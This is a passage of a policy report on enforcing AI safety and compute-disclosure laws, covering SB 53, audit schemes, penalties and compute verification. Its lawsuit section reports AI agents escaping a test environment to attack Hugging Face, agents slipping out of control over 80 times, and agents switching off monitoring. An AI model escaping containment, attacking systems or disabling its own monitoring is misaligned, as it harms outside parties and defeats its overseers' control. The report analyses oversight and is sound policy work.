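SB 53 sets no standard form for disclosures, and California keeps no list of the companies the law covers, so nobody can count the missing documents. The closest substitute for a count is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The survey, done just before the law took effect, compares the published safety policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It also covers smaller developers, such as Magic and Naver, that may never have trained a model above California's threshold.

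| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

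All 12 companies describe how they will oversee their policies, but a third of them have no conditions for stopping development. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so some policies look firmer than they are. Amazon gets credit for capability levels, but it says in its policy that the developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Meta made a more definite promise to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk level if the company couldn't reduce the risk.

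Other researchers scored company frameworks against practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median company scored 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score only 51 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because AI is younger than those industries, but the gap between 18 and 51 percent shows that most companies could promise much more without going beyond what a competitor already does.

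*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discusses how California should put SB 53 into practice. It treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state still has to make. As the report describes it, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and on government bodies to check the claims. One of the report's thirteen writers now works for the California office that receives SB 53 filings and another for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

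*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so the state will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year has gone roughly as the group predicted. The first prominent allegation of a breach came from campaigners who had compared two of a company's public documents.

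### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework links that rating to safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

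OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's view that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report published with the model.

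Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. This second complaint seems stronger, because if a company first explains an exception in the document announcing the model it covers, outsiders can't tell whether the company is clarifying an old rule or making up a new one.

The exception is hard to test. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. When a rule depends on something nobody can measure, the company has to judge whether it applies, even if the rest of the rule is precise.

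OpenAI explains in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but was treating it as High as a precaution. If it had chosen the lower rating, the Midas Project would have had no case. Companies will notice that a disclosure law can punish candour in this way. A legislature could reduce the problem by making companies publish the test results behind each rating, so that they would have to justify low ratings too.

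Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have taken public action on the allegation since.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

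California eventually sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta later opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice says it is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

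The front page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53, the new transparency law. Unfair competition covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so the state could perhaps still use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim. But its lawyers evidently didn't think SB 53 was enough by itself.

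California alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state's Department of Justice says the company responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

OpenAI disagrees. Its spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and had worked constructively with the Attorney General. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the dispute.

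Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI has published embarrassing facts about itself. In September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two federal agencies, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Weeks later it reported that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. But if a company chooses which incidents to describe, readers may be unable to tell how many there were, even if it describes each one honestly. A register of training runs would have the same weakness if developers could choose which runs to enter.

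In August, OpenAI also called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendments Engadget describes would add safeguards but no new publication requirements.

### Complying by changing the policy

A company can avoid such a dispute by changing its policy, as Anthropic did two weeks after the Codex allegation. In December 2025, METR had counted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among the eight with conditions for stopping development. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which no longer promises a pause whenever safeguards fall short. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and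 risk reports.

Anthropic argued that the world would be no safer if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. Critics thought it had abandoned its most important promise at about the time when keeping it might have started to put the company at a disadvantage. A company that continues training without adequate safeguards could comply with the new policy in circumstances where it would have broken the old one.

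SB 53 allows this kind of change to a framework, and its rules on changes may not have applied here. Anthropic had published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it could rewrite its better-known policy without necessarily changing the legally binding document. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised now has to follow both documents.

The rewrite was at least public and dated, so outsiders could compare the two versions and argue about the missing pause. Readers of OpenAI's framework, by contrast, learned about the autonomy condition from a safety report on one model. A legislature probably shouldn't stop companies from revising their policies, because some revisions will be improvements. It could require companies to wait a few months before a weaker rule takes effect, so that they can't drop a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

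### What developers disclosed without a duty

Disclosure was getting worse before these laws took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came from the researchers revising their questions and adding secretive companies such as xAI. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

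IBM scored highest in the index, with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. In the European results, however, the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's models or for two from Writer, the only other company in the index that disclosed its final training compute. xAI also got slightly better grades for usefulness than OpenAI. IBM and Writer may have summaries that the lab missed, or reasons to think they don't need any. Even so, a company's general openness seems to be a poor guide to whether it will complete a particular form.

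### What went with specific answers

The enforcement date had the clearest effect of any feature of these duties. Developers had known about the European form for a year, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI apparently began to use it only when the Commission could enforce it. The date increased the number of summaries much more than it improved their quality. British companies responded to the tax campaign in much the same way, publishing their missing strategies quickly but not very well.

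The standard form seems to have helped readers more than it changed developers' behavior. Developers using the same form received grades from A+ to F, so the form can't explain why some disclosed so much more than others. Their commercial secrets and legal worries probably mattered more. But the form made omissions obvious. Anyone can see that a developer has left out the websites it crawled, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a disagreement about what OpenAI's framework meant.

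No law makes developers publish an exact compute figure, so there is hardly any evidence yet on whether requiring a number produces better answers. The transparency index shows that most developers won't volunteer one. The count of more than 80 incidents suggests that a regulator can sometimes get a number the public didn't have, though that one took an official investigation.

If California's account of OpenAI is right, developers may also give vague answers when they have to send information to a named recipient. But a subpoena is an unusual test, because a company that expects to be sued will have its lawyers write the answers. It might be franker in a routine filing. Outsiders can't tell how good the technical documents are that developers must give the EU's AI Office on request.

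This evidence comes from very few cases. The 64 European grades cover only 28 providers, many of which probably reuse text from one model to the next, and a single research group assigned all the grades. The evidence from California is one disputed allegation and one untested lawsuit. Only the enforcement date allows even a rough before-and-after comparison, and new models and press attention that arrived at the same time could also have affected disclosure. A deadline and a standard form impose so little burden that this evidence is enough to justify including them in a compute law, but it doesn't show whether developers would report their compute accurately.

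## Audit powers, independent auditors and penalties

Developers are more likely to report their compute accurately if someone can check the figure and punish a false one. Tax authorities have long done both. Britain's HMRC checks a company's tax return in a fairly fixed order, and a regulator could adapt most of the steps to a disclosure statement.

### How HMRC checks a return

To decide which companies deserve attention, HMRC first rates its largest businesses on a four-step scale from low to high risk, based on their record, internal controls and openness with officials.

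HMRC then compares the tax return with third-party reporting, which is data from people and businesses other than the taxpayer, who usually have no reason to lie. Employers report each worker's pay, banks report interest, and Schedule 23 of the Finance Act 2011 lets HMRC demand bulk data from card-payment processors and many other businesses.

If something looks inconsistent, HMRC can open an enquiry and send an information notice under Schedule 36 of the Finance Act 2008, requiring any information or document it reasonably needs to check the company's tax position. HMRC can also send a notice to a third party, such as a supplier, but it generally needs the taxpayer's agreement or a tribunal's approval. The company can withhold legal advice, and its auditor can usually withhold audit working papers. The penalty for ignoring a notice is £300 at first and then up to £60 a day, although a tribunal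 can add a much larger penalty if a lot of tax is at risk.

Schedule 36 also lets officers enter business premises and inspect the assets and documents there. They normally give seven days' notice, but they can come unannounced if an authorised officer agrees. They can't force their way in, and a company that turns them away risks a penalty only if a tribunal approved the visit.

HMRC can then replace the company's figure with its own. It has four years to issue an assessment, six if the company was careless and 20 if the error was deliberate. The maximum penalty is 30 percent of the missing tax for a careless error, 70 percent for a deliberate one and 100 percent for a deliberate one that the company also concealed. HMRC reduces the penalty if the company discloses the error.

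A company that disagrees with HMRC can ask for an internal review or appeal to an independent tribunal. The company generally has to show that the assessment is wrong, whereas HMRC has to prove the misconduct behind a penalty.

### The Danish audit experiment

The best-known evidence on what keeps taxpayers honest comes from a Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, analysed in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit.

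An earlier version of the paper, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3 percent for income reported by a third party and 37 percent for income reported only by the taxpayer. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. Of every 1,000 kroner of income, Danes hid about 3 of the 950 that third parties reported and 18 or 19 of the remaining 50.

Kleven and colleagues found that the threatening letters also made people report more of their own income, and that the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit. Their NBER paper, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the country's low evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

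The tax authority randomly chose whom to audit and whom to threaten, but not which income third parties reported. Some people may prefer cash work because it is easy to hide, which would explain part of the gap between 0.3 and 37 percent. Auditors also miss some hidden income, so the true figure for self-reported income is probably higher. The study covered individuals, whereas a large company could press a supplier to report a convenient number.

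Even so, the result is worrying for a compute law, because developers' compute totals are almost entirely self-reported. Ordinary Danes hid more than a third of the income that only they knew about, and companies with billions of dollars at stake probably won't all report honestly either.

### Applying the steps to a disclosure statement

| Step | Compute total | Governance account |
|---|---|---|
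| Risk scoring | Totals just below a threshold, sudden changes, past corrections | No exceptions reported, or the same text as last year |
| Third-party reports | Chip sellers and cloud providers | Outside evaluators and business customers |
| Information notice | Purchase records, logs of computing jobs, the full calculation | Committee minutes, deployment logs, test results |
| Inspection | Data centres and the systems that record jobs | Safety controls in use, interviews with staff |
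| Assessment | The regulator's own figure, with reasons | A published list of errors and omissions |
| Penalty | A share of revenue | A share of revenue |
| Appeal | Independent tribunal | Independent tribunal |

A regulator could check the compute total more easily than the governance account, because other companies hold records of the same chips. It would depend much more on information notices and interviews to check the governance account. Schedule 36 doesn't let HMRC force anyone to attend an interview, so a law copied from it would lack the most important power for finding out how a committee reached a decision.

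Appeals also need to work differently from tax appeals. HMRC can wait years for disputed tax and charge interest, but a disputed risk decision may concern a model that goes on sale next week. While an appeal continues, an AI regulator should be able to publish a notice that it disputes the developer's statement.

Several things that HMRC takes for granted don't exist for AI.

No government appears to keep a complete register of who owns which AI chips. Sellers know their first customers, but chips can change hands, so a register would have to include resales and leases. Google is a harder case because it designs its own chips and trains models in its own data centres. It would face an independent check only if the companies that make those chips reported them.

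**Duties on cloud providers.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be misused in cyberattacks. It doesn't appear to have adopted the rule, which left out American customers. A disclosure law would need to make each provider report annually on every customer who uses more than a set number of chip-hours.

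The law should require companies to keep the logs showing which chips ran which job for at least six years after a training run ends. British companies must generally keep tax records for that long. California's five-year rule for redacted documents doesn't cover these logs, so a company could delete them long before an enquiry began, perhaps only to save storage.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal plan from OpenAI, Khan (2026) considers the cost of scarce experts a bigger obstacle for a government evaluator than the cost of computing. She cites a draft House bill that implies funding of about $100 million a year. Most people who know how frontier training works have worked at the labs, so a regulator would have to hire from the companies it checks. Khan recommends cooling-off periods and recusal rules.

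### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in early July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds that California uses must hire an auditor every year.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed version, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. It bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and forbid it to copy them or take notes.

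The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Even the state's emergency agency and Attorney General receive only the redacted copy. This is a strange choice, because officials can't tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

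Qualified auditors will be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that accounting firms may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or financial independence. The law calls for auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Khan notes that common standards for auditing frontier AI don't exist yet.

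The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege in audits. This is normal legal advice, but it suggests how companies may respond to the audit requirement. A developer that sends every awkward document through its lawyers to claim privilege would make the audit less useful without breaking any rule on access.

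Other states are preparing to supervise auditors. California has created a registry that AI auditors must join before offering audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised legislators on some of these measures.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor each year, on much the same terms as in Illinois. "Very large" developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. A developer would count as very large if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $5 billion and it spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

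The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework and the developer's risk controls were good enough, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the report first. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any material limits on that access. Officials could see the full report on request and order an extra assessment at any time.

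The bill lets the developer choose its verification organisation and doesn't specify who pays, though it directs the department to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The department could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified weren't safe enough. But the bill protects these organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That would encourage new firms to enter the market but weaken their incentive to do the job well.

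Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and it remains before Congress. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits.

The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing new duties on developers in several areas, including independent audits and disclosure about a model's training where it relates to catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. States could also lose the power to require compute figures. The bill as introduced doesn't require developers to publish a compute total, so supporters of a compute law have reason to push for adding that requirement.

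### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no healthy market for AI verification exists, so the government should do the work itself at first. Some officials would test models, and a standing team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. Private verifiers would come later, and only for kinds of risk where the regulator had certified that enough of them were competent.

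In the second phase, the developer would choose one accredited verifier for each risk, and the government would also carry out its own examination. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. If two assessments differed markedly, there would be extra scrutiny, and a verifier could lose its accreditation. The government would permanently carry out a share of the examinations and would always judge for itself whether a safety framework is good enough.

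Under the group's August 2026 plan, which is not a bill, developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. The group opposes legal immunity for verifiers once the public depends mainly on their work, a position that conflicts with the FRONTIER Act.

Khan also takes seriously the option of having government officials examine labs themselves. She argues that certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, which is hardly the case with about five frontier labs. The number of assessments could still grow as those labs release more models.

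### The Commission's powers and the labs' own pledges

The European Commission already has the power to examine developers directly. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information, including the compute record that developers must keep. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission chooses the experts, and the developer doesn't pay them. However, neither article mentions entering a data centre, so an evaluator may learn little about the machines that trained the model.

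The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer since its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see decisions as they happen, which an annual auditor cannot. An embedded evaluator at the invented company would have known on the day run B was released that its test report had not yet arrived.

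The pledges are voluntary, so a company could end its arrangement with the evaluators when it became inconvenient. Public coverage of the pledges did not make clear who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whether they could publish criticism. There are similar doubts about the external auditors promised in the White House accord.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Status |
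|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary, with limits on notes and copying | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Developer, from licensed bodies | Not specified | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Bill before Congress |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government; later developer and government | Government for its own examiners; developers, through a fund, for verifiers | Model tests and inspection of safety practices | Proposal |
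| EU Commission | Commission | Commission | Documents, information and the model, including source code | In force |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Not settled in public | Whatever the developer agrees to | Voluntary pledge |

The American audits would mostly test whether a company kept its safety promises. A disclosure law that used the same auditors would also have to require them to give an opinion on whether the reported training compute is correct under the counting rule, within a set margin of error.

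### What financial audit teaches about independence

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved Enron's false accounts for years before the fraud destroyed the firm, which weakens the Transparency Coalition's argument that its collapse should make other auditors careful by proving that a single fraud can destroy them.

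Researchers disagree about how far fees distort an auditor's judgement. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no evidence that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Neither study could test what happens when someone other than the company chooses the auditor, because listed companies almost always choose their own.

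An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did test this, using pollution audits rather than financial ones. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it is good evidence for paying AI verifiers through a fund and letting the regulator assign them.

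Someone also has to inspect the auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the American audit regulator could inspect with those in countries that blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses at their clients. But inspection alone doesn't make audits reliable. In 2023 the regulator found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, although the sample was weighted towards risky audits.

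Khan mentions rotation, which makes companies change auditors every few years, as a standard remedy, but it looks less promising for AI. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) studied Italy, where listed companies must rotate auditors, and found higher costs and lower audit quality in the first years after a change. With only a few competent AI auditors, rotation could regularly replace an auditor who understood a developer's systems with one who didn't.

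Independent auditors also need to check a company's claims against outside data. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for several years accepted documents from the company and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. An auditor who accepted an AI developer's own list of chips would make the same mistake.

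### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will report falsely if it expects to gain more than it loses. If it gains G from a false report, faces a fine of F, and has a probability p of detection and punishment, the fine deters it when:

p × F > G, or p > G ÷ F

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would equal about 11 minutes of revenue for a hypothetical developer that earns $47 billion a year. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same developer could be fined up to $1.41 billion.

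Suppose a false compute figure earns the company $50 million, only about nine hours of revenue, perhaps by letting it avoid tests that would have delayed a release.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Never deters |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Never deters |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 13.7% |
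| EU, 3 percent of revenue | $1.41 billion | 3.5% |

Under California's maximum, a company would profit from false reporting even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose $1 million and keep the other $49 million. A court could count several violations, but it would have to count more than 50 for the company to lose money. The FRONTIER Act figure depends on counting a false statement as a new violation every day until the company corrects it, which a court might not accept.

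The 3.5 percent is also too optimistic. Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. If the company expected a tenth of that penalty, the necessary chance would rise to about 35 percent. A gain of $500 million would have the same effect.

Fines for breaching lesser duties are even lower. A developer that operates in Illinois without registering owes $1,000 a day, which this company would earn in less than a second. The FRONTIER Act would set the fine for the same failure at $10,000 a day. Such fines may persuade a company that forgot to register, but not one that wants to avoid registering.

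Tax penalties look weak by the same arithmetic. A British company that deliberately conceals tax must pay the tax plus a penalty of up to the same amount again. Evasion would be profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below half, and for most taxpayers an audit is much less likely than that. They mostly pay anyway, at least partly because third-party reports make a lie about wages almost certain to be caught. Legislators can raise a fine with one amendment, but even a $1.41 billion fine won't deter false compute totals if nobody can detect them.

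### What the arithmetic leaves out

Damage to a company's reputation can cost it more than the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly had earlier found that companies caught polluting lost little beyond their legal costs. Investors and customers punish a company that cheated them more readily than one that harmed strangers. A developer that published a false compute total could face either outcome, depending on whether investors had relied on the figure.

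An **injunction** is a court order to do or stop something, and it can halt a company's sales. The invented developer earns about $129 million a day, so losing one day of sales would cost it far more than SB 53's maximum fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce the reporting duties. The Commerce Secretary could separately suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day and prison for wilful violations. A judge is unlikely to halt a product over a modest error in a compute total, but might well order the company to publish a corrected figure.

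**Personal liability** deters false statements because an executive who receives none of the $50 million and could lose their career has much less reason to sign one. The state laws fine the company, so this deterrent would depend on a signed certificate like the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

Whistleblowers make violations more likely to be detected, which is the weakest part of deterrence. Illinois protects staff who report a violation to the state, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors every quarter. But the protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs in a data centre and knows that the declared compute total is wrong might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

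Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where American law often gives them a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so the same scheme would pay nothing on it, but would pay at least $141 million on a fine of $1.41 billion. Larger fines therefore improve detection as well as punishment if the law gives whistleblowers a share.

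### Reaching foreign developers

As written, most disclosure laws would cover foreign companies. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and generally requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Illinois registration duty applies to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, which would seem to include a Chinese company selling access to its model in Chicago.

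Checking a foreign developer's disclosures is much harder than claiming jurisdiction over it. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London held that HMRC could send a Schedule 36 information notice to Jimenez, a taxpayer living in Dubai. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Britain's Serious Fraud Office, acting under a different statute, couldn't make the American engineering company KBR hand over documents it held abroad. A British AI law should therefore specify that information notices cover records held outside the country. Even then, British inspectors couldn't enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without permission.

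A regulator has some leverage if it can shut companies out of a market. For years China stopped American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China allowed the inspections. An AI regulator could suspend sales by any developer that refused to comply with an information notice. The threat would work best in a market as large as the EU or the United States, because a developer might leave a smaller one, such as Britain.

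A suspension would do little to a developer that gives its model weights away. People can keep using copies they have downloaded, and the developer may have no local revenue to lose. A regulator could order local cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but that would punish its users more than its developer.

Tax authorities in more than 100 countries and territories have agreed to exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts automatically every year, so HMRC can learn about an account in Singapore without asking its owner. No such agreement covers chip sales or cloud computing. A British regulator that doubted an American developer's compute total would have to ask the developer, or hope that the US government had the records and would share them.

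## Checking compute figures against chips, power and records

In a disclosure statement, a company claims that every reported run used the stated compute, that it left no run out, and that its governance account matches what happened. A regulator needs different evidence to test each claim.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, distinguishes false reports about known work from unreported work. A regulator can test the figure for a known run by repeating part of the training, but to find an unreported run, it has to add up what all the company's chips did and look for a gap.

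Compute records provide little evidence about the governance account, so a regulator has to check it against minutes, deployment logs and interviews. In the earlier invented account, the committee stopped run C on 9 September. The company's job logs would show whether its chips were still training that model on 10 September, but not why the committee stopped the run or whether the members had read the test results. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud provider would have to see a customer's code and data to confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test.

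The table lists eight methods from simplest to hardest. The readiness ratings come mainly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which studies how American officials could track exported chips. The column on trade secrets is a rough judgement.

| Method | Claim it tests best | Access needed | Trade secrets exposed | Readiness |
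|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and cloud invoices | No run left out | Accounts of the company and its suppliers | Prices, suppliers | Records exist now |
| Chip inventories | No run left out | Visits to data centres | Size and layout of the fleet | Usable now |
| Electricity use | No run left out | Utility bills or a site meter | How busy each site was | Usable now for rough checks |
| Scheduler logs | Both compute claims | The company's internal systems | Experiments, utilisation | Records exist; audits of them are new |
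| Staff interviews | All three | Private time with staff | Anything the employee knows | Usable now; reliability unclear |
| Classifying workloads | No run left out | Chip readings or outside sensors | Little, if the data stay secure | Usable with honest companies; unproven against cheats |
| Re-running parts of a run | Stated compute | Code, data and model weights | Nearly everything | Needs research |
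| Records signed by hardware | Both compute claims | New or modified chips | Very little, if the design works | Needs research |

### Invoices and customer records

Chip sellers and cloud companies keep records of what they supply so they can bill for it. A regulator can compare the chips a developer says it bought with the sellers' sales records, and the chips it says it rented with the cloud companies' bills.

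Records of chip sales are incomplete. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think nobody could follow every chip through this network, so they suggest tracing a random sample from the original order to the data centre. They rate document checks as only slightly effective, since companies can forge papers or buy through obscure subsidiaries. The checks should work better on frontier developers, who order so many chips at once that a purchase they hid would probably still appear in the records of a seller, a shipper and a lender.

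Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much compute each customer receives through rented chips. The cloud provider would collect its allocation logs and bills, convert each job's chip-hours into FLOP with the hardware formula, add up each customer's jobs and check the sum against the hours it billed. It would report the totals twice a year.

If the provider can't measure utilisation, it has to assume a standard figure, and that figure can determine whether a developer must report. The hypothetical run A used 50 million chip-hours, which come to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and 1.08 × 10²⁶ at 60 percent. Only the higher estimate crosses the American threshold.

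Customer records are only useful if the provider knows who the customer is. "Know-your-customer" duties, which come from banking, require a business to establish a customer's identity before serving it. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who use compute on a frontier scale, which a disclosure duty would need. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American export rules still didn't directly cover cloud access to chips as of July 2026. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let officials regulate such access.

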